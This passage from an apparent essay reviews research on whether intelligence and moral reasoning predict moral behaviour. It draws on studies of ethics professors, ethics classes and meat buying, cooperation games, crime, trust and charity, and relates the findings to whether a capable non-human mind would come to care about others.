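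Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) tested this by combining 111 studies in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* The most common questionnaire for measuring moral identity lists qualities such as being caring, fair and honest, and asks how much people want to have them. Moral identity correlated with moral behaviour at 0.22, and the figure was almost the same for helping others, avoiding antisocial behaviour and following ethical standards at work. Moral identity therefore predicts conduct no better than moral reasoning does.

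Even 0.22 may be slightly too high, because people who want to look good can exaggerate both how much they value honesty and how honestly they behave. The correlation was 0.25 when participants reported both their moral identity and their behaviour, and 0.21 when researchers observed the behaviour or asked someone else about it. The difference is small, so exaggeration can't explain most of the correlation. In ten studies that measured moral identity indirectly or used an experiment to bring it to mind, the correlation was only 0.11. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that indirect measures may be less accurate, or that a brief reminder may do little to change how people see themselves.

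Reasoning, identity and emotion each leave most of the variation in conduct unexplained. If they were uncorrelated, the three together would account for about 0.238² + 0.22² + 0.18² = 14 per cent of it. They probably overlap, which would make the true figure lower. Some of the remaining variation reflects people's situations, as Hartshorne and May thought, and some comes from the difficulty of measuring conduct.

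Blasi's theory also implies that an agent with no concern for being moral could learn what fairness requires and still have no reason to act on it. The correlations can't show whether reasoning ever makes anyone start to care about being moral.

### Multiplying the first two links

If ability improves conduct only by improving moral reasoning, we can estimate how much better intelligent people should behave from two correlations. Corcoran and colleagues found that ability and moral reasoning correlate at 0.24, and Wu and Liu found that moral reasoning and ethical behaviour correlate at 0.238. A person one standard deviation above average in ability would then be 0.24 standard deviations above average in moral reasoning, and 0.238 of that advantage would carry over to conduct, so ability and conduct would correlate at 0.24 × 0.238 = 0.057.

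Nadia, whose ability is two standard deviations above average, shows how little that is. People as able as she is would behave on average about 0.11 standard deviations better than the mean, or better than about 55 per cent of people. Differences in ability would account for roughly 0.3 per cent of the variation in conduct. Other estimates from the same research give somewhat different products:

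| Estimates used | Ability and reasoning | Reasoning and conduct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large samples; immoral behaviour in general | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.03 |
| All samples; ethical behaviour | 0.24 | 0.238 | 0.06 |
| Small samples; recorded delinquency | 0.33 | 0.336 | 0.11 |

For immoral behaviour and delinquency, the table omits the minus sign, so a positive figure always means that better reasoners behaved better. The last row overstates the link because it combines the small studies of ability with comparisons that include a far higher proportion of offenders than the general population.

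The calculation assumes both correlations hold for the same kinds of people and the same kind of moral reasoning. Most of Corcoran and colleagues' participants were students who took the DIT, while Wu and Liu included children and adults who took various tests. The calculation also assumes the tests are accurate. Correcting for measurement error in the DIT would raise the middle figure from 0.057 to about 0.07, and better measures of conduct would raise it further.

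The product is too high if some other influence, such as careful parenting, improves both moral reasoning and conduct, because only the part of the 0.238 that reasoning causes should be multiplied.

The least plausible assumption is that ability affects conduct only through moral reasoning. Fairchild reports that the more intelligent children in Hartshorne and May's study were also more honest. Some may have had little reason to cheat on a vocabulary test because they already knew the answers. Intelligence may also help people foresee that they will get caught, or help them get away with it. If ability also had a direct effect of 0.10 in favour of good conduct, a figure invented for illustration, the overall correlation would rise from 0.06 to about 0.16. An equally large effect in the other direction would lower it to about −0.04, meaning that more intelligent people would behave slightly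 worse.

If studies that directly compare intelligence with conduct find a correlation well above 0.06, better moral reasoning, as these tests measure it, probably explains only part of that correlation. Intelligent people might behave well because they foresee consequences better, and foresight is just as useful to someone with selfish aims.

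## How ethics professors and ethics students behave

The correlation between moral reasoning and conduct is weak, but most of the people studied had spent little time on moral theory. Professors of ethics work on it for a living, and they can be compared with colleagues who have similar educations and careers but specialise in logic or chemistry. If practice in moral reasoning improves conduct, ethicists should behave somewhat better than those colleagues.

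The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying how ethics professors behave. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), they conclude that on average ethicists behave much like other professors.

### Library books, emails and conference fees

Schwitzgebel first studied missing library books, searching the online catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for 275 fairly obscure philosophy books of a kind that mostly specialists borrow (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*). Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the other philosophy books. The ethics books were no older than the others, and people borrowed them about as often. But nobody knows who took the missing books, and students may have taken some of them.

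In a later study of the professors themselves, Rust and Schwitzgebel sent ethicists and other professors short emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, asking about office hours, for example. Ethicists replied to 62 per cent, other philosophers to 59 per cent and professors in other departments to 58 per cent. Even with more than 3,000 messages, these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

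From 2006 to 2008, the American Philosophical Association had no way of enforcing its conference fees, so people could speak at its meetings without paying. At its Pacific meetings in those years, 74 per cent of participants in ethics sessions paid, compared with 76 per cent in other sessions. In the voting records of five states, ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments all averaged about 1.1 votes a year. Political scientists voted 10 to 15 per cent more often than the rest, but political philosophers did not.

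Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked philosophers at a conference to rate the conduct of particular colleagues. Of those who answered, 44 per cent rated an ethicist in their department above a colleague who worked on metaphysics or the theory of knowledge, and 30 per cent rated the ethicist lower. This is the most favourable result for ethicists on conduct in general, but it came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics.

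Schwitzgebel and Rust combined the results of 17 measures by counting how often people fell short of a norm. Ethicists fell short in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent of 9,568. Allowing for chance, ethicists probably do between 1.5 percentage points better and 0.8 points worse than other philosophers.

That range is narrow enough to exclude even a modest benefit. Wu and Liu found that moral reasoning correlates with conduct at 0.238. If that correlation holds here, and ethicists reason about morality half a standard deviation better than other philosophers, they should have fallen short about 18 per cent of the time.

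The main weakness is the choice of measures, since emails and conference litter make up a large share of the observations. Giving each measure equal weight made little difference, with ethicists at 30.1 per cent and other philosophers at 31.0 per cent. Ethicists could still be better people in ways that are hard to count and that nobody recorded, such as how gently they speak to their children.

### Strict views and ordinary dinners

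Meat and charity seemed the most likely topics to show a difference, because ethicists write a lot about both and argue for specific acts. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 573 professors. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Later in the survey, 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors in other departments.

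The 37 per cent of ethicists who had eaten meat could all belong to the 40 per cent who did not call it bad, so these figures don't prove that ethicists eat what they condemn. The comparison between groups is better evidence. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only a little less likely to have eaten it the evening before. The survey was too small to measure that second difference precisely, and ethicists could be anywhere from 18 points less likely to slightly more likely to have eaten meat.

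More ethicists than others also said they never ate mammal meat (27 per cent, against 20 and 14). However, respondents' answers about their weekly habits were inconsistent with their answers about the previous evening, and Rust and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people weren't entirely truthful.

The results on charity are just as hard to interpret. About two thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3 per cent of their income, compared with 42 per cent of other philosophers and 63 per cent of professors in other fields. But half the survey forms came with a promise that the researchers would give $10 to charity if the professor replied. The promise raised the response rate from 59 to 67 per cent among other philosophers, the group that reported giving least. The rate stayed at 59 per cent among ethicists, and the promise had no clear effect on professors in other fields.

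One research team had done all of this work. In an independent survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schoenegger and Wagner (2019) again found that ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. On some other issues, ethicists' views were more lenient than their colleagues'.

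### Why the practice might not show

Rust and Schwitzgebel give five explanations without choosing among them, and Schwitzgebel later added another. Several fit the data about equally well but have different implications for a reasoner that isn't human.

Perhaps moral reasoning has little effect on what people do. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares it to a lawyer arguing a client's case, because people use it to defend what they already feel or intuit. Ethicists would then behave like their colleagues because they have similar intuitions, and their training would mostly make them better at defending themselves. If this is how reasoning works in general, a non-human mind would keep its original aims as it became more capable, and we couldn't predict its behavior from its skill in moral argument. Haidt himself, though, thinks reasoning has some influence, especially when people argue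 with each other.

Reasoning could also have large effects that cancel out. An ethicist who would rather stay at home on election day may think it over, find no good excuse and go to vote. Another who wants to keep a library book may come up with an argument for keeping it that a less practised reasoner could not have found. If the two happen equally often, ethicists will look average. There is no reason to expect the same balance in a different kind of mind. The first ethicist votes partly because she wants to do the right thing. An agent without that wish would gain only the ability to produce excuses, which it would need only to persuade others.

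Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, suggests that most people try to be about as good as those around them. He imagines Max, an ethics professor who has concluded that eating meat is wrong. Max tells his class so, answers each objection, and then has a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. He now thinks less of everyone's conduct, including his own, but because his friends and colleagues eat meat, he can go on doing it without falling below their standard.

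Some experiments support this idea. In Arizona's Petrified Forest, 8.0 per cent of visitors stole wood when a sign said that many earlier visitors had taken some, compared with 1.7 per cent when a sign asked them not to. But 92 per cent of visitors took nothing after reading the first sign, so, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges, most of them may have been following a fixed rule. If he is right about people, a non-human reasoner's conduct would depend on whom it saw as its peers and whether it cared about matching them. Humans have good reason to care because they live in groups, but a powerful machine might not.

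Two of the other explanations count less against the convergence claim. One is that ethicists improve only on the narrow questions they study. At philosophy conferences, 2 of the 67 people in environmental ethics sessions left litter behind, compared with about 8 expected at the rate in other sessions. The German-speaking vegetarians also fit this explanation, although tidy people may be drawn to environmental ethics and vegetarians to animal ethics. A mind that had time to study every practical question might improve in every area, if it wanted to act on its conclusions.

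The other possibility is that people with weak moral intuitions are more likely to take up ethics, and use arguments to reach the standard that others reach without effort. Reasoning would then improve their conduct, but comparing them with other professors couldn't show it. This would be encouraging for minds that lack human feelings, though these ethicists presumably had some moral feelings to start with.

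To rule out such differences between people who choose ethics and people who don't, researchers need to decide who studies it.

### An experiment with students' lunches

Until recently, few studies had directly measured whether ethics classes change students' conduct. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only four, two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that the classes had no overall effect.

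Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, report a much larger study of 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read a ten-page article against eating meat by the philosopher James Rachels, talked about it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article and film about giving to charity. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone was tracking their purchases.

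Two of the researchers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments for vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat after the class on meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, given his results with professors. The students did buy less meat. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups.

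Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. Many students seem to have cut down a little, and the change lasted at least several weeks. Students in the meat groups were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent), but this opinion correlated only weakly with what they bought (−0.13).

One reason for caution is that the researchers could not fully randomise the groups, although students did not know which topic their group would cover when they enrolled. Another is that when the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, 18 students in each condition used it for a meal without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests no effect.

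The charity groups read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a stranger's life. Afterwards they were no more likely than the meat groups to call luxury spending unethical, and they were less willing to give it up. The researchers didn't measure donations, so we can't tell whether the article affected what students gave.

### Argument, film or classmates

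It was unclear what had changed the students' purchases in the 2020 study, because some had watched the film and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore repeated the study with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time about half the students saw the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The comparison group was students who weren't taking any of the courses.

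| Group | Purchases with meat, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat ethics | 28%, 25% | 52%, 45% |
| 2020, charity ethics | 28%, 29% | 52%, 52% |
| 2021, meat ethics with film | 30%, 21% | 51%, 37% |
| 2021, meat ethics without film | 30%, 25% | 50%, 47% |
| 2021, comparison group | 31%, 30% | 52%, 53% |

The film was probably not essential. Students who had only the article and the discussion changed their opinions as much as those who saw the film, and they also bought less meat. But the purchase evidence is shaky, because the researchers had receipts for only 57 of these students. The drop in meat buying was barely statistically significant across all purchases and not significant for the larger ones. The teaching assistant's diet made no detectable difference to purchases.

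The influence of classmates is harder to rule out. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent to 79 per cent across groups. In one classroom, a student stood and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow.

This could explain why a single class changed students even though decades of study don't seem to change professors. A lively discussion may persuade a student that people like her are giving up meat, while a professor can see whether his colleagues still eat it. Or professors may have changed as much as they were going to while they were still students.

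Neither study compared Rachels's argument with a plain description of factory farms. He argues that meat production makes animals suffer, and that enjoying the taste isn't a good enough reason to cause that suffering. The facts alone may persuade a student who already dislikes cruelty to animals to eat less meat, while someone who doesn't care whether animals suffer could follow every step of the argument and still order meat. The experiments therefore can't show whether reasoning gave any student a new concern for animals or helped them act on one they already had.

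### How this compares with other attempts

At Occidental College, also in California, a talk on the climate and health effects of meat had a similar result. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of purchases among students who heard it, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), a summary of a longer analysis by Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), reports a reduction of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years and more than 100,000 meals. It is not obvious how to reconcile the two accounts. The talk also mentioned the students' own health, so some may have changed their diets for selfish reasons.

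The effects of other attempts have faded sooner. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat ate less of it than a control group during the month, but three months later the control group had cut down just as much.

In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined the results of 41 randomised studies, which had about 87,000 participants in total. On average, the interventions reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations, and by almost nothing after a correction for unpublished failures. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for health and 0.09 for the environment. None of the three effects was reliably different from zero.

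Green and colleagues think earlier reviews were more optimistic because those reviews included weaker evidence. In one of them, nine of the ten largest effects were on attitudes or intentions rather than on what people ate. But Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, argues that Green and colleagues left out small studies unnecessarily, handled missing data badly and guessed at many effect sizes. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their criteria, the average effect rose to 0.20.

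The main analysis doesn't include the Riverside experiments, but dividing the fall in meat purchases by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice puts them on roughly the same scale. For all purchases, the effect is about 0.07 in the 2020 study (3.3 percentage points divided by 45) and 0.15 in the 2021 study. The first matches the average in the meta-analysis and the second is about twice as large, so a philosophy class seems to work at least as well as most other ways of persuading people to eat less meat. A student who buys 100 meals and snacks on campus would choose meat about three to seven fewer times.

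## Intelligence in cooperation, crime and self-serving argument

Intelligence is weakly linked to moral reasoning, and moral reasoning is weakly linked to conduct, but intelligence may also affect conduct in other ways. People who score higher on intelligence tests cooperate more in long games, commit fewer crimes, trust strangers more readily and give to charity more often. These findings are the best behavioural evidence for the convergence claim. However, people usually benefit from cooperating and obeying the law, so a selfish person with enough foresight would do much the same. To distinguish benevolence from farsighted self-interest, researchers need to study cases where behaving well requires a sacrifice and brings no benefit in return.

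### When it pays a selfish player to cooperate

Suppose Ana and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ana cares only about her own points. In a single round, she gets more by defecting, whatever Ben does.

Repeating the game changes her calculation. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one, and that Ben cooperates until Ana defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If Ana always cooperates, she can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … points, which adds up to 3 / (1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

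3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Ana's expected points if she always cooperates | Ana's expected points if she defects from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.75 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

While the game looks likely to continue, Ana behaves just as a kind player would. If she knows that a round is the last, she defects because she has no future cooperation to protect.

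Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could make the same calculation, counting paperclips instead of points. The result depends on Ben's power to retaliate. If Ana could force him to keep cooperating whatever she did, she would get 5 points in every round by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, and no value of δ would make cooperation the better choice for her.

### Cooperation in repeated games

In 2008 the economist Garett Jones combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance exam. The study compares universities, which also differ in wealth and culture, so it can't show that the cleverer students within each university cooperated more. Hartshorne and May's averages for school classes had the same limitation.

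Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel later gave the players themselves a test of visual patterns. A pair's average score helped predict whether both would cooperate, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round. But a player's own score did not predict how often that player cooperated.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, went further by controlling whom people played with. Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play. The researchers put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling them why. Of about 100 participants asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that intelligence was the reason.

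In the main version, students played one repeated prisoner's dilemma after another for 45 minutes, each time with a new partner and with a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

Low scorers were as willing as high scorers to cooperate in principle, and the two groups agreed equally often that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. But low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which earned them 2 extra units in that round and lost them more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse of attention in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. High scorers were at least as quick as low scorers to punish a partner who defected.

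If intelligence makes people kinder, high scorers should also have cooperated more in other games. The researchers tried several:

| Game | What a player gains by breaking a working arrangement | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 0.75 chance of another round | A little now, at a larger cost later | Large |
| A game in which both can settle for a compromise | A little now, at a larger cost later | Clear |
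| Prisoner's dilemma, 0.5 chance of another round | A little now, at a smaller cost later | None, apart from one session |
| Stag Hunt, in which both do best by choosing the same joint project | Nothing | None |
| Battle of the Sexes, in which one player must accept the smaller prize | Nothing | None in earnings, though high scorers took turns more |

Ability therefore mattered most when a player had to give up a small immediate gain for a larger later one. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector earned 50 and the other player 12. When the chance of another round was 0.5, lasting cooperation would still have earned more than defection, but trying to start it was riskier. A player gains by opening with cooperation if at least about 16 per cent of partners will reciprocate when the chance is 0.75, but about 38 per cent must do so when it is 0.5.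 High scorers mostly stopped cooperating when the risk rose, and Proto and colleagues conclude that they are "not unconditional cooperators".

These results don't show that the high scorers were ruthless. In sessions that mixed the two groups, the low scorers cooperated more and earned more than they did among themselves, and the gap in earnings had narrowed by the end. A benevolent player might also stop cooperating with people who exploit her. But foresight explains the whole pattern without assuming that the high scorers care more about their partners.

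Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, separated the two explanations more directly. They sorted 162 Spanish students by reasoning test score and by altruism, measured by how much of €10 each student gave to a stranger. The students first played ten single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, then three ten-round games, each with one partner.

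In the single rounds, where cooperating could only lower a player's own payoff, altruistic students cooperated more and students who reasoned well cooperated less. In the first ten-round game, where a good reputation could bring later gains, students who reasoned well cooperated more. By the second and third such games, neither trait made any difference, because everyone had learned how the game worked. Cooperation stayed at around 40 to 60 per cent until the last round, when it collapsed.

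Intelligent people also seem to adjust their play to their partner. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In one version of the Battle of the Sexes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. This is discouraging for the hope that a very capable machine would cooperate with people, since it would always know that its partner was less able.

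### Crime

More intelligent people commit fewer crimes. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, Stewart-Williams describes a 2015 study in which Joseph Schwartz and colleagues examined nearly all Finnish men born in 1987, more than 20,000 in total. The higher a man's IQ at military service, the lower his odds of having a criminal record between the ages of 15 and 21. The decline was nearly linear and appeared for every type of crime they examined.

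The link between lower intelligence and crime also appears when researchers ask people what crimes they have committed, so it can't be explained entirely by clever offenders being better at not getting caught. The link seems to be stronger for violent and repeated offending.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Skipping school may lower children's scores on intelligence tests, and teenagers in trouble may not try very hard on them. Poverty can both hold back a child's abilities and draw him into crime. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, accounted for some of these factors by comparing Swedish brothers, who share parents and usually a neighbourhood. The link between ability and convictions for violence remained between full brothers, but was about half as strong as in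 the population.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the link between intelligence and crime. Mears and Cochran (*What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, 2013) found that in an American sample both the least and the most intelligent people offended less than those in between. They warn that rich and poor people's IQ scores may overlap too little for statistical methods to separate the effect of IQ from that of social background.

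Even if intelligence reduces crime, the reason may not be benevolence. Crime often leaves the offender worse off, especially if he has good prospects. A bright young man thinking of robbing a shop has more to lose than a less intelligent friend, and may find it easier to imagine being put on trial. Crime statistics also record only the worst conduct, so they can't show whether intelligent people treat others better than the law requires.

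### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust looks closer to goodwill, but its link with intelligence depends on upbringing. In *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), Chris Dawson analysed survey data on 24,140 British adults and found that the link was only about half as strong after a disadvantaged childhood. The link was also weaker in poorer countries.

According to PsyPost, Dawson measured trust with one question about whether most people can be trusted, and intelligence with five short tests, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute. He counted a childhood as disadvantaged if it included at least two of four hardships, such as growing up outside a two-parent household. Participants took the tests as adults, so the hardships may already have affected their scores.

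It is not obvious why a poor childhood would halve the effect of intelligence on trust if intelligence made people more trusting by making them kinder. The result is easier to understand if, as Dawson thinks, intelligent people learn faster whether trusting others benefits them. In any case, trusting someone means predicting how they will behave, and a person doesn't need to be kind to do that well.

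Economists can separate trust from good conduct with a trust game. One player sends money to a stranger, the experimenter increases the amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Sending money may be a good investment, but returning it in a single anonymous game brings no reward, so returning money is the better test of character. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) reports two studies in which people who were better at checking their intuitive answers sent more but did not return significantly more.

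A study of about 1,000 trainee truck drivers is more favourable to the convergence claim. Stephen Burks and colleagues had the drivers play a game in which partners sent each other money, and found that the more intelligent drivers sent more. When they moved second, they also returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. The game ended after the second move, so they had nothing to gain by rewarding generosity. A sense of fairness can therefore explain why they did it, but foresight can't. This fairness falls short of benevolence, because the same drivers gave less to ungenerous partners.

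### Giving when nothing comes back

The largest study of intelligence and generosity supports convergence better than any of the games does. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) linked the military test scores of about 1.2 million Swedish men to official records made decades later. The records showed whether a man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, had voted in the 2009 European election, and had lived in a household that owned a car that ran on a cleaner fuel.

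Men with higher scores did all three more often. Those in the top band gave to charity more than five times as often as those in the bottom band. Elinder and Erixson also compared twins with each other to allow for family background. The table gives the relative increase in each behaviour per standard deviation of ability, with the figures for all men also converted into correlations.

| Behaviour | Increase, all men | Increase, between twins | Correlation, all men |
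|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% | 0.19 |
| Voted | 30% | 11% | 0.26 |
| Had a cleaner car | 14% | 13% | 0.05 |

If ability improved conduct only by improving moral reasoning, the correlation between ability and conduct would be about 0.06. The correlation between ability and charity is three times that, and about twice that when twins are compared with each other. Most of the effect must therefore come from something other than the moral reasoning that Kohlberg's and Rest's tests measure, unless other differences between the men produce it.

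Elinder and Erixson found that income explained little of the link between ability and giving. Tax relief doesn't seem to explain it either, since gifts did not cluster at the amount that qualified for relief. In a separate survey of 581 of the men, those with higher scores also described themselves as more altruistic, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) presents the results as a sign that intelligence directly affects behaviour that benefits others.

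The twin comparison is strong evidence that family background is not the only cause. It can't rule out other explanations, because not all the twins were identical and one twin may have had different friends or a different job. The records also don't contain motives, and Elinder and Erixson say they don't regard these behaviours as solely, or even mainly, prosocial. A man may vote to lower his own taxes, or give because his colleagues do. A more intelligent man who cares about strangers as much as his brother does may still give more often, because he reads more about distant famines and more easily sees what a donation would do. In that case, intelligence would help him act on his concern without having increased it.

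In a dictator game, one person gets some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing in return, so giving can't be an investment. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dictator giving*, ran the game with 1,161 students, who had €10 each and gave away 31 per cent on average. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test gave about 20 cents less on average, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of giving. Personality and feeling mattered more. Agreeable students gave more, and those who said a positive emotion such as empathy had guided them gave about 90 cents more than those who said they had decided rationally.

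Other experiments have had mixed results. Elinder and Erixson list four in which more intelligent people gave less in such games, two that found no link and three in which they gave more. *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, by Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), may help explain the differences. They gave 98 people 24 choices about dividing money, and sorted them by whether they tended to check their intuitive answers. The reflective people were more selfish when giving reduced their own share. When their own share was fixed and only the other person's was at stake, they gave significantly more than the rest, so they seem to have had some goodwill, but not enough to give up their own money.

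The findings from the Swedish registers and the dictator games may both be right. A student in a laboratory has little reason to think that the stranger in the next room needs €5 more than she does, whereas a charity raises money for people who plainly need it. An intelligent person who cares about need would therefore give to the charity and keep the €5. A less flattering possibility is that intelligent people give to charity for the thanks and good reputation, which an anonymous transfer doesn't bring. Researchers could test this by letting a large and varied sample give to a charity without anyone, including the charity, being able to find out who gave. If the more intelligent people still gave more, that would be good evidence that intelligence and concern for others are correlated.

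### Reasoning in defence of what one already wants

Skill in argument, like foresight, helps people get what they want. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. On this model, a person who hears about an act quickly feels that it is right or wrong, judges it by that feeling, and then looks for reasons to support the judgement. These reasons mostly influence other people, by giving them new feelings about the case. Haidt thought that people reasoning alone only rarely reach a verdict against their first feeling or change their minds by imagining someone else's position.

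Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a small study he ran with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000. They told 30 students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

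Critics think the students had better reasons than Haidt allowed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people don't believe such an affair would be harmless, so they still have a reason to object, whatever the interviewer says. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded these people and those who thought incest wrong in itself, hardly anyone left looked dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who cite harm often don't apply the same principle to other risky acts, which suggests that they picked the principle to fit their verdict.

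This dispute is about an unusual taboo, and it doesn't settle how people reason about a debt or a promise. But if Haidt is right about how individuals reason, a more intelligent person would mainly be better at defending the feelings she started with, as ethics professors may be. David Perkins and his colleagues found some support for this in 1991. People with higher IQs gave more arguments about a public question, but the extra arguments were for their own side.

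In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether mathematical skill can serve the same purpose. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. In these results the cream did harm, since 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. The large number 223 makes this easy to miss, and most people got it wrong. People who were good with numbers did best.

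Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. This time, participants were more likely to find the correct answer if it supported their political side than if it contradicted it. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 points among people who were good with them. Kahan attributed the larger gap to skilled participants doing the full calculation only when they disliked the obvious answer.

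If this were generally true, it would count against convergence, because greater ability would drive opponents further apart. Later studies have mostly not confirmed it. Nurse and Grant reported a similar pattern in 2020 with a question about climate change, but a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that the political gap widened with numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample.

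Reasonable prior beliefs may also explain some of the original result. Someone who has read a lot about gun laws may have good grounds for expecting a ban to work, and would be sensible to double-check a table that suggests otherwise. Kahan's experiment can't separate the effect of these beliefs from the effect of what people wanted to be true.

The failed replications remove a reason to think that ability makes people more biased, but they don't show that it makes people less biased. In the 2023 study, people who were good with numbers were no less prone to political bias than anyone else, so better numeracy alone would not bring two able opponents closer together.

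## Where concern for others comes from in human development

People often use intelligence and skill in argument to get what they already want, so the convergence claim depends on how people come to care about others. Reasoning might produce that concern, or only help people act on concern they already have. Useful evidence comes from toddlers, many of whom help others before they can follow a moral argument, and from adults who understand moral rules but don't seem to care about them.

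### Toddlers who help strangers

At 18 months, most children can say only a few words. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 children of this age would help a man they had just met. In one task, he accidentally dropped a marker pen and reached for it but couldn't get it. In another, he tried to put magazines away in a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors.

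A child might pick up a marker just because she likes picking things up, so each of the ten tasks had a control version. In one, the man threw the marker on the floor on purpose and showed no sign of wanting it back. In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help than in the control version. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, though he never praised or rewarded them. They took about five seconds on average, and usually acted before he had looked at them or mentioned his problem.

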